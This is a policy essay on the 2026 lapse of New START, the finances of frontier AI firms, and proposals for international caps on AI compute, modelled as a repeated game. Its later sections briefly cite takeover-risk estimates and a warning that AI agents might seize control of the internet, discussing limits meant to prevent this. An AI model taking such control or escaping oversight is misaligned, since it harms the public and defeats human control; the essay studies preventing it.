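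The 2021 extension of New START is stronger evidence that caps can last. By then Russia had, by its own account, replaced most of its Soviet-era nuclear weapons, so it had less need of the treaty's protection. President Vladimir Putin and President Joe Biden nevertheless extended the treaty by five years without changing its terms. Something other than saving money kept the cap in force, most likely the information each side got from inspections and a shared wish to avoid surprises.

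The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that New START allowed only one five-year renewal. Once that renewal was used in 2021, it was clear that the limits would end on 5 February 2026 unless the two governments agreed on something new. The Washington naval treaty, by contrast, continued by default until a party gave notice.

### From suspension to expiry

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its talks with the United States on a successor to New START stopped. In August Russia suspended inspections, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to its numerical limits. The next month a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*.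 When the Biden administration offered to discuss nuclear limits separately from the war, Russia refused.

President Donald Trump revived the economic argument for limits in February 2025, when he told reporters that he wanted to meet Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and propose that all three countries halve their military budgets. He said there was no reason to build new nuclear weapons when the countries already had so many, and that the money could be spent more productively. Putin called it a good idea. China's foreign ministry answered that the country with the largest military budget should cut first. Within months Trump was promising a defence budget of $1 trillion, and Landay reported that analysts thought rising nuclear costs would make it harder to deliver.

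Limits on nuclear arms could not have produced the saving Trump described. Nuclear forces account for 8.4 per cent of planned American defence costs over ten years, according to the Congressional Budget Office's figures, so even abolishing them would save only that share. Long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, with their warheads, make up a little over half of the nuclear cost. A treaty that cut their cost by a third would save about 1.6 per cent of the defence budget.

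On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump's press secretary said the offer sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Trump himself called it a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) interprets the remark as a sign that he would let the treaty lapse.

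New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump rejected an extension, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). He wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) recounts a report that negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. On 11 February Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

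Without inspections, neither side can easily check such a promise. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, who study nuclear weapons, observe that Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits without its definitions or verification. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), they suspected that each side could now do more or less as it liked. American submarines could return to sea with more warheads on each missile, and the navy could probably reopen the four launch tubes it had disabled on each boat.

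### The position at the end of 2026

No new talks had begun by the summer. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's end. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, he said that the Americans were not yet talking openly of adding warheads but had confirmed that they were ready to use their reserve capacity. On 5 August, when any six-month understanding would have run out, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused dialogue under current conditions. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that a Kremlin spokesman said at the end of September that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time.

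Trump, Putin and Xi then held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, with denuclearisation as Trump's stated goal. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on arms limits. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, lists agreements on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, immunity for state officials and the statement on nuclear war, but none on halving military budgets.

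China had the least reason to agree to limits. It had more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A cap at equal numbers would let China build several thousand more, which neither rival would want, while a cap at present numbers would keep China inferior, as the naval ratios had kept Japan.

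### War, China and money

The war in Ukraine did most to prevent a successor treaty. Governments on good terms negotiated New START in about a year, and after February 2022 the two sides lost nearly four years in which they might have negotiated its replacement. The war also ended the inspections. CFR says Russia's actions, including the invasion, contributed directly to the treaty's end, and CSIS places the suspensions in a longer record of Russian violations and withdrawals. Yet the war does not explain why Washington did not accept Putin's offer in 2025, when Trump was seeking better relations with him.

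American officials gave other reasons, chiefly China. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, US Secretary of State Rubio (2026) put the Chinese arsenal in the low 200s in 2020 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. He argued that a treaty with Russia alone was obsolete. China was undermining a cap it had never joined, as Brazil had a century earlier. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, also objected that New START left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia has a large lead.

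The growth of China's nuclear arsenal probably explains why many in Washington no longer wanted the limit of 1,550. It is a weaker reason for refusing a one-year pause, since China could not have caught up within a year. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Liang also reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if the limits ended. If she was right, a pause would have served the Americans too. Some of Trump's advisers may simply have wanted no limits on American forces. CSIS describes what the United States could do without them, from putting stored warheads on existing missiles, which could roughly double the number deployed, to buying more bombers and submarines.

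Money did little either to prevent the expiry or to bring it about. Rubio did not mention cost, and neither side claimed to have left because it could now afford to build. The United States was facing its highest nuclear bills in decades, which should have made it keener on a cap if the cap had saved anything. But it would have gone on replacing its submarines, missiles and bombers under New START, and the cheapest way to exceed the limits was to load warheads it already owned. It would therefore have saved little by keeping the limits and spent little by breaking them quickly. In the game's terms, the net cost k was small at the point where the treaty restrained anyone, even though the two arsenals as a whole were enormously expensive.

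Russia may have had a better financial reason than the United States to keep the limits. It spent about 7 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2024, mostly because of the war, and CSIS thinks practical difficulties make a large expansion of its missile and bomber forces unlikely. Putin's offer to keep the limits gave up no weapons that Russia could easily have built, and it would have held back a richer rival with thousands of warheads in storage. The American government had no comparable financial reason to accept.

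## Who pays for frontier AI, and who would save from a cap

Governments paid for the ships and missiles that their treaties capped, so a cap could save them money. Private companies pay for most of frontier AI and hope to earn back more than they spend. If they succeed, a cap on computing power would cost them money, and the budget motive that helped bring about the pacts of 1902 and 1922 would be missing. The companies' accounts for 2026 show spending and revenue both growing very fast, but not yet a dependable profit.

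### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

Five American companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By comparison, the United States is spending about $1 trillion on defence this financial year. Three of the five, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft, are the largest cloud companies, which rent computing power to others. Meta builds mostly for itself, and SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI. The figures for all but SpaceX come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's blog that collects what the companies tell investors.

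| | Plan for 2026, in January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, in October ($ billion) | Guidance for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | will accelerate |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | – |
| SpaceX | – | up to 88 | – |

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud division. Still, the first four companies together spent 84 per cent more in that quarter than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks their spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports a projection of $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030 for a similar group, with Oracle in place of SpaceX. If that is right, spending will stop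 growing after 2027.

The money buys more computing power each year because chips improve. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, while the cloud companies' capital expenditure grew by about 70 per cent a year. Epoch's October update, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, put growth in newly sold computing power at 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

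OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped frontier labs, including Google's and Meta's, probably had under half. The labs also use many of their chips to answer customers' requests instead of training new models, so a cap on training alone would leave most of the world's AI spending untouched.

The builders can no longer pay for all this out of their own earnings. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter it was negative at all five companies except Microsoft. Fitzgerald puts the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow at $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In a single week of October, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion, Microsoft raised $25 billion from bonds, and Meta announced plans to sell $95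 billion of new shares.

Outside investors thus have some of the influence that the London banks had over Argentina and Chile, though no two or three of them could stop construction. Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street analyst whom Ma quotes, expects the largest companies to keep finding money. Borrowing costs have already risen sharply for smaller cloud companies.

### Government money

US government spending on AI is small compared with these sums. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories over several years, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four largest private spenders together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The government contributes more through the tax code, which lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the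 year they buy them.

The Chinese state plays a bigger part. The third round of its national chip fund, which the finance ministry and state banks set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Local governments and state-owned telecom companies also pay for data centres, so the fund is only part of state spending. Private firms also invest heavily. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, which is more than the whole fund.

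A cap could therefore save the Chinese treasury some money, but only if it covered the factories and data centres that the state supports. It would directly save the American treasury almost nothing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances on 26 October when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses on record, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into its shares, and it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

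Anthropic's operating loss, which leaves out that charge, was $693 million. Its adjusted result, which also leaves out the shares it gives its staff and some charitable gifts, was a profit of $1.6 billion. The operating loss is the better guide to whether building frontier AI is profitable, because staff shares are a real cost to the owners. On that measure, Anthropic roughly broke even.

Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. At the end of 2025, its revenue had not covered its computing costs. Its capital expenditure was only $482 million in the half-year, because it rents most of its capacity from cloud companies.

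Renting doesn't make the spending easy to stop. Tully counts $630 billion in seven infrastructure contracts, and Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) gives a total of $900 billion, probably because it includes more leases and other deals. About $70 billion of that $900 billion is due within twelve months. At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $46 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing to meet that bill. The company told investors to expect further losses.

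OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does not plan to list its shares until 2027, and its audited accounts for 2025 became public through a journalist. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they showed revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the figure for 2025.

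AI investment is expanding and, in the United States, it is private, but whether it is profitable is uncertain. The cloud companies earn well from renting out chips. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that Microsoft's grew by 48 per cent. But part of that revenue comes from labs that are paying with investors' money, and that part will last only as long as the labs can find customers or new investors.

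### Gartner's gap

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from the research firm Gartner (2026), which expects AI providers to spend about $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030, nearly $1 trillion of it in 2026. To cover that spending, pay for the borrowing and earn a 12 per cent return, the owners of the data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue over the period. Gartner forecasts that they will receive no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). It adds that over $3.5 trillion of the investment could be exposed to impairment, meaning that the owners would have to record it in their accounts as worth less than they paid. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter 2026) notes that the consultancy Bain had recently found a similar mismatch.

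The comparison understates the return on spending late in the period, because a server bought in 2030 adds its whole price to the $7 trillion but has at most a year to earn anything by the deadline. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty. A longer horizon would narrow the gap, though probably not close it, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

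Forecasts of AI revenue have also been unreliable. Few people in 2025 would have predicted Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If revenue across the industry grew a quarter as fast as Anthropic's has, Gartner's ceiling would soon look too low. Gartner's forecast is still useful for judging a cap, because it describes a world in which building frontier AI loses money and every builder might welcome a reason to stop.

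### The fall in November

Investors had started to worry about this before the American midterm elections of 3 November. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent, their worst day ever, even though its cloud business was booming. The next day the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of the spending plans and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

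Shares rose strongly after the Democrats made large gains in the elections, then lost about $3 trillion on 5 November. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reports that chip and AI companies led the fall and that investors feared new Democratic governors would pause data centres. According to Barrett (2026), in *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash*, it was the worst day since April 2025, though prices partly recovered on the 6th after good employment figures.

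President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. In their opinion piece *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) call this a rewriting of history. They point out that AI shares had been falling for weeks, and that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its value soon after Gartner's estimate. They think investors had recognised that the industry was building too much.

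The timing doesn't establish the cause. Fear of regulation fits the date better, since Gartner's estimate was three weeks old by then and voters had just rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But the results were largely known on 4 November, when shares rose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026) leaves the cause open, and both fears probably contributed.

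The two explanations have opposite implications for a cap. Investors who sold because governors might stop construction must have thought it was profitable, but those who sold because the industry had built too much thought it was losing money and might have welcomed a limit on every company. Paul Kedrosky, an analyst whom MacCarthy and Klaus cite, takes the second view and thinks the political backlash might save the AI companies "from themselves".

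Investors kept paying for AI. On 18 November Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81 billion. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well short of the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that people had expected in October.

### The September calls to slow down

The strongest sign that the labs might want a limit came two months before the share sale. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies in a post on X to slow the development of the most advanced models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take control of the whole internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, and said that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him and called the risk of human extinction from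 AI unacceptable. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote that Amodei was right.

Chipmakers' shares fell when markets opened on Monday. 李's *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？* ("Does slower AI development mean capital spending has peaked?") reports that the South Korean memory chipmaker SK Hynix lost more than 6 per cent and Samsung 4 per cent. The American memory chipmaker Micron was down nearly 5 per cent before trading began in New York. Some investors thought the fall was an overreaction. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X, argued that slower research would not directly change spending on chips, power and data centres, and might let the industry move from building to earning money from what it had built. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring, doubted that other developers would slow down.

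Events since then support Leung. Six weeks after the calls, Amazon and Alphabet kept their spending plans for 2026, and Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion only because suppliers had delivered late. Every company that commented on 2027 expected to spend more.

A joint slowdown would let each lab put off the next expensive round of research without falling behind, which is the same bargain that Britain, the United States and Japan made over battleships. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, says that a coordinated slowdown could ease the labs' financial strain, but finds that public evidence does not establish that saving money was the three men's motive.

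The labs' finances give mixed support to the suspicion. OpenAI had good reason to want relief, because it was losing heavily and its compute bill was due to triple. Anthropic had much less reason to. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and had just had its first half-year of positive cash flow. It was also about to sell shares, and a call for slower progress could easily have lowered their price. Amodei may still have seen a commercial advantage, because a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, suggested more cynically that the warnings might be hype meant to cover up a real slowdown in growth.

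All of these accounts are compatible with what the three men wrote in public. In the naval and Soviet cases, historians could distinguish thrift from other motives only when they had minutes of private meetings, and nobody outside the labs has the equivalent. The best substitute is the contracts the companies signed. Anthropic entered the autumn with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments that it could not cancel, which suggests that spending less was not its main aim.

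### Who would save and who would lose

The labs would save the most from a cap on training, because they would no longer have to buy a larger training run each year to keep up. The savings would come slowly, because Anthropic, for example, would still owe the non-cancellable part of its contracts, much as the United States in 1922 still had to pay builders for half-finished battleships. But Anthropic could use the spare capacity to serve customers, while the battleship hulls had no second use.

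MacCarthy and Klaus think a cap would be good business. They argue that existing models are capable enough for almost all ordinary business uses, and that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11 per cent of revenue from the company's tools. But they report that companies are moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the cap did not apply to the developers of those models, they would catch up with the labs that had stopped, as Brazil did with Argentina and Chile.

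In the second quarter, Anthropic brought in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that average, a cap on all computing power, including the power that serves customers, would cost a lab about two dollars in sales for each dollar it saved in rent.

Much of what the labs saved would come out of the cloud companies' income. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. The cloud companies could probably rent out some of the chips that the labs gave up, because they have other customers and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Their cash flow would also recover if they built less. But Amazon would have to give up some growth. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. By the end of September, Alphabet had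 committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and a cap would not release it from those contracts unless their terms allowed it.

Chipmakers have the most to lose. One professor told Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* that they should benefit whichever lab wins the race, while each lab risks being overtaken by a rival. A cap takes away that advantage. If it froze the world's stock of AI chips, and chips last six years, buyers would need to replace about a sixth of the stock each year. In 2025, when the stock tripled, the year's purchases made up two-thirds of it. Sales of computing power would therefore fall by about three-quarters. Shipyards faced a similar loss in 1922, but their one customer had already decided to accept the cap. Chipmakers have many customers worldwide and could try to sell to those outside the cap.

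It is harder to say whether shareholders would gain from a cap, because a typical pension fund owns shares in all of these companies. The fund would gain if the cap prevented the overbuilding that Gartner fears and lose if it cut short a profitable boom. Yardeni thinks limits on finance, power and political tolerance are healthy because they make the boom more durable. The share price falls in September and on 5 November suggest that most investors expected a loss, at least at first.

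Governments would lose economic growth under a cap. Epoch AI calculates that $1 trillion a year of AI investment is about 3 per cent of American output, although part of it pays for imported chips and adds nothing to that output. Companies can deduct the cost of servers at once, so the boom lowers their tax bills now and will raise them later only if the investment proves profitable. A cap could therefore bring in more corporate tax for a few years and less after that.

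The treasury might save indirectly. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm that Ma cites, expects a slower buildout to reduce inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. The American government owes investors more than $30 trillion, so a drop of a tenth of a percentage point in its interest rate would eventually save it about $30 billion a year. That saving is unlikely to persuade any finance minister to sign a treaty, but it is the closest thing Washington has to a budget motive.

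### The repeated game with revenue

In the repeated game set out at the start, revenue makes a cap harder to sustain. With the prize of 10 and the δ of 0.8 used before, a cap lasts when the net cost k and the danger d add up to at least 2. If building costs 3 a year and earns nothing, the cost alone is enough to sustain the cap. If building costs 3 and earns 5, the net cost is −2, so the cap lasts only if the parties put the danger at 4 or more, which is higher than the cost of building.

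The table replaces the invented earnings with figures from the accounts and forecasts above, each scaled to a cost of 3. The prize and δ stay the same.

| | Earned for every 3 spent | Net cost k | Danger needed for the cap to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Gartner's forecast through 2030 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, operating result | 2.88 | 0.12 | 1.88 |
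| Anthropic, first half of 2026, adjusted result | 3.33 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| The example above | 5 | −2 | 4 |

The rows are only a rough guide to a party's incentives. They are averages, whereas a company deciding whether to build more cares about what the next data centre will earn. They also mix single companies with a whole industry, and the prize of 10 is arbitrary. Still, the danger needed is more than ten times as high when calculated from Anthropic's operating result for the first half of 2026 as when calculated from OpenAI's accounts for 2025, so a negotiator learns little from a claim that AI is or isn't profitable without knowing whose accounts it uses and for which period.

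If 3 stands for $1 trillion a year, roughly what the largest companies may spend in 2027, then a danger of 4 is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 4 per cent of American output. A government would perceive that much danger if, for example, it saw a 4 per cent chance each year of a disaster that cost a full year's output. The losses Amodei warned of, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would fall short even if they happened every year. Under Gartner's forecast, the danger needed to justify a cap is only about $180 billion a year, so the same losses could be enough. Altman's fear of extinction would justify a cap in either case, if governments shared it and thought extinction at all likely.

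The answer also depends on what the cap covers. Suppose building still costs 3 and earns 5, but 4 of the 5 come from customers who would go on paying for existing models. New building then earns only 1, for a net cost of 2, so a cap that covers only training holds even without any fear of danger. MacCarthy and Klaus have this case in mind. It weakens over time if customers leave for better models elsewhere, because keeping the 4 then depends on building too.

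Companies and governments also weigh different things. A lab counts its own costs and revenue, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, just as most of the damage from CFCs fell outside the countries that made them. A government can count the danger to all its citizens, but it pays little of the cost of frontier AI, so a cap would save it little money. Labs would therefore agree to a cap mainly because of the cost, k, and states mainly because of the danger, d.

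A crash in AI investment would bring companies and governments closer together for a while, because companies losing money would want relief and governments would have less growth to protect. But a cap signed then could depend on returns staying poor. If AI later earned 5 for every 3 spent, the danger needed to sustain the cap would rise from about a half, on Gartner's figures, to 4.

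## Proposed caps on AI compute and what could keep them in force

No group of states has agreed to cap AI computing power, but by December 2026 several detailed proposals existed. The strictest would ban large training runs worldwide. Others would limit how much computing power labs use for research, or how much risk they may take. Governments would save little money under any of them, so their main reason for adopting a cap would have to be fear of what AI might do. The proposals differ in who would bear the cost and in what would keep the parties complying once that fear faded.

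### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, until developers can build it safely. The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its R1 model, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

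Inspectors could enforce such a limit because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Member states would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and give inspectors access to data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little harm. Inspectors could not detect a better algorithm by counting chips, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer.

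The labs could keep selling their existing models but could not train larger ones, perhaps for decades. Chipmakers would lose much of their market. The research ban and the 16-chip rule would also restrict universities and small firms, even though they are nowhere near the frontier. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. They accept this because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable.

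In the repeated game, their treaty depends almost entirely on the danger d. To address the outsider problem that undid the Argentine-Chilean pact, they add sanctions for states that stay out, access to AI infrastructure for states that join, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

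### A limit on the share spent on research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a plan that would restrict less of a lab's business. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 labs should use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable. They could use the rest to serve customers, check for misuse or study safety. Each lab would publish an account of how it had used its chips, and independent auditors would verify it. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities work to about 20 per cent.

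| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A lab earns nothing from research until it produces a model that customers will pay for, but it earns money at once from computing power used to answer customers' requests. The example company could serve about 2.7 times as many requests without buying more chips. Its revenue would rise by less, because it would probably have to cut prices to fill the extra capacity. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested reserving at least 70 per cent of computing power for outside customers so that companies could keep earning. Another 25 per cent would go to safety research that the company had to publish. A company that used this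 share for secret work on capabilities would have to give the results to its competitors.

The drawback comes later, when the lab would have released its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among serving customers, safety research and capability research. When the lab takes chips from capability research, its customers wait longer for better models. The lab may also lose customers to any developer outside the cap that keeps improving its models.

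Gan's results partly favour the opposite policy. In his main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if development goes at full speed. Moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts that to 51 per cent. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. If his model is right, society could get most of the safety benefit without delaying any model, but the labs would lose revenue immediately and would probably resist that more than a delay.

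Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would add about a year before AI systems doing AI research cause a very rapid advance. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something stronger, such as MIRI's treaty. Their cap therefore has to last only a short time, which is an advantage if fear fades quickly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) considers an alternative rule that labs may use only models several months old for their research. It rates the cap as equally good or slightly better, because the cap slows progress immediately, and describes using both as ideal.

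A lab that adopted the cap voluntarily would still need its rivals to follow. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company can slow its own work but not anyone else's, and that investors have priced years of contracts on the expectation that work will move quickly. Audited accounts would let each lab see whether the others were complying, but would not by themselves give a lab that was falling behind a reason to comply.

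### A ceiling on risk

The earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project also includes limits that do not depend on counting chips. The American government could bar labs from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. It could also require each lab to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1 per cent a month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees. The group arrives at that figure by assuming that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the rule could cut this to about 40 per cent if there are three leading labs.

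Under the ceiling, a lab that could show its work was safe could keep going, while others would have to slow down, use safer but less efficient algorithms, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved. The AI Futures Project thinks this would give labs a reason to adopt safer algorithms together, because doing so would lower each lab's estimated risk.

Whether the ceiling lasted would depend on the assessors. The group expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and warns that a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. Companies would probably succeed more often once the public had stopped worrying. A limit on the share of computing power leaves less room for argument than a judgement about safety.

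A law that binds only American companies would also leave China free to keep racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of an American-Chinese pause, finds that if the other country does keep racing, domestic limits can lower the leading country's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's. The AI Futures Project is less worried. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, partly because Chinese labs learn from American models, and that the United States could speed up again in time.

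### Equal ceilings and fixed ratios

MIRI's ban sets the same ceiling for everyone, whereas a cap on the share of computing power that labs can spend on capability research preserves existing inequalities. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If labs in both countries spent 15 per cent of their computing power on capability research, American labs would still be using about nine times as much. The naval powers disagreed over the same issue in 1934, when Japan wanted a common upper limit and the United States wanted to keep the existing ratios.

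Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China in computing power to slow down. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If China puts half its unit into research, the United States can match it with half a unit and have 8.5 left for other uses, 17 times what China has left. The American lead in research speed is smaller than its lead in computing power, because many researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival does research about 1.9 times as fast.

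China has less reason to like an unequal ratio. Salib and Goldstein, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expect it to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Beijing will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted an inferior naval ratio in 1922 because it limited the United States, a richer rival that could otherwise have pulled much further ahead. China might reason the same way if it came to expect the gap to widen. But Japan left the system once its navy doubted that Americans would spend their wealth on warships, so an unequal cap lasts only as long as the weaker party believes the stronger one would otherwise build more.

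### How a compute cap should end

Finke, who studied how an AI agreement might end, surveyed the exit terms of nine treaties, including the Washington naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None of the treaties included a condition for ending it once it had achieved its purpose. The exit terms mainly dealt with parties that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year term for a cap on training compute between the NATO countries and China. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to rival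 the members. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, although the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes twelve months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

The Washington treaty is one of Finke's precedents, but his appendix misdates its end, putting Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period". Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than thirteen years after it signed, and the caps on numbers lapsed two years later. The mistake matters because Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no capable outsider exists. He is right that the treaty bound its members for the whole minimum term, but it ended on the first date it lawfully could, so it's a poor example of a cap that lasts once members are free to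 leave.

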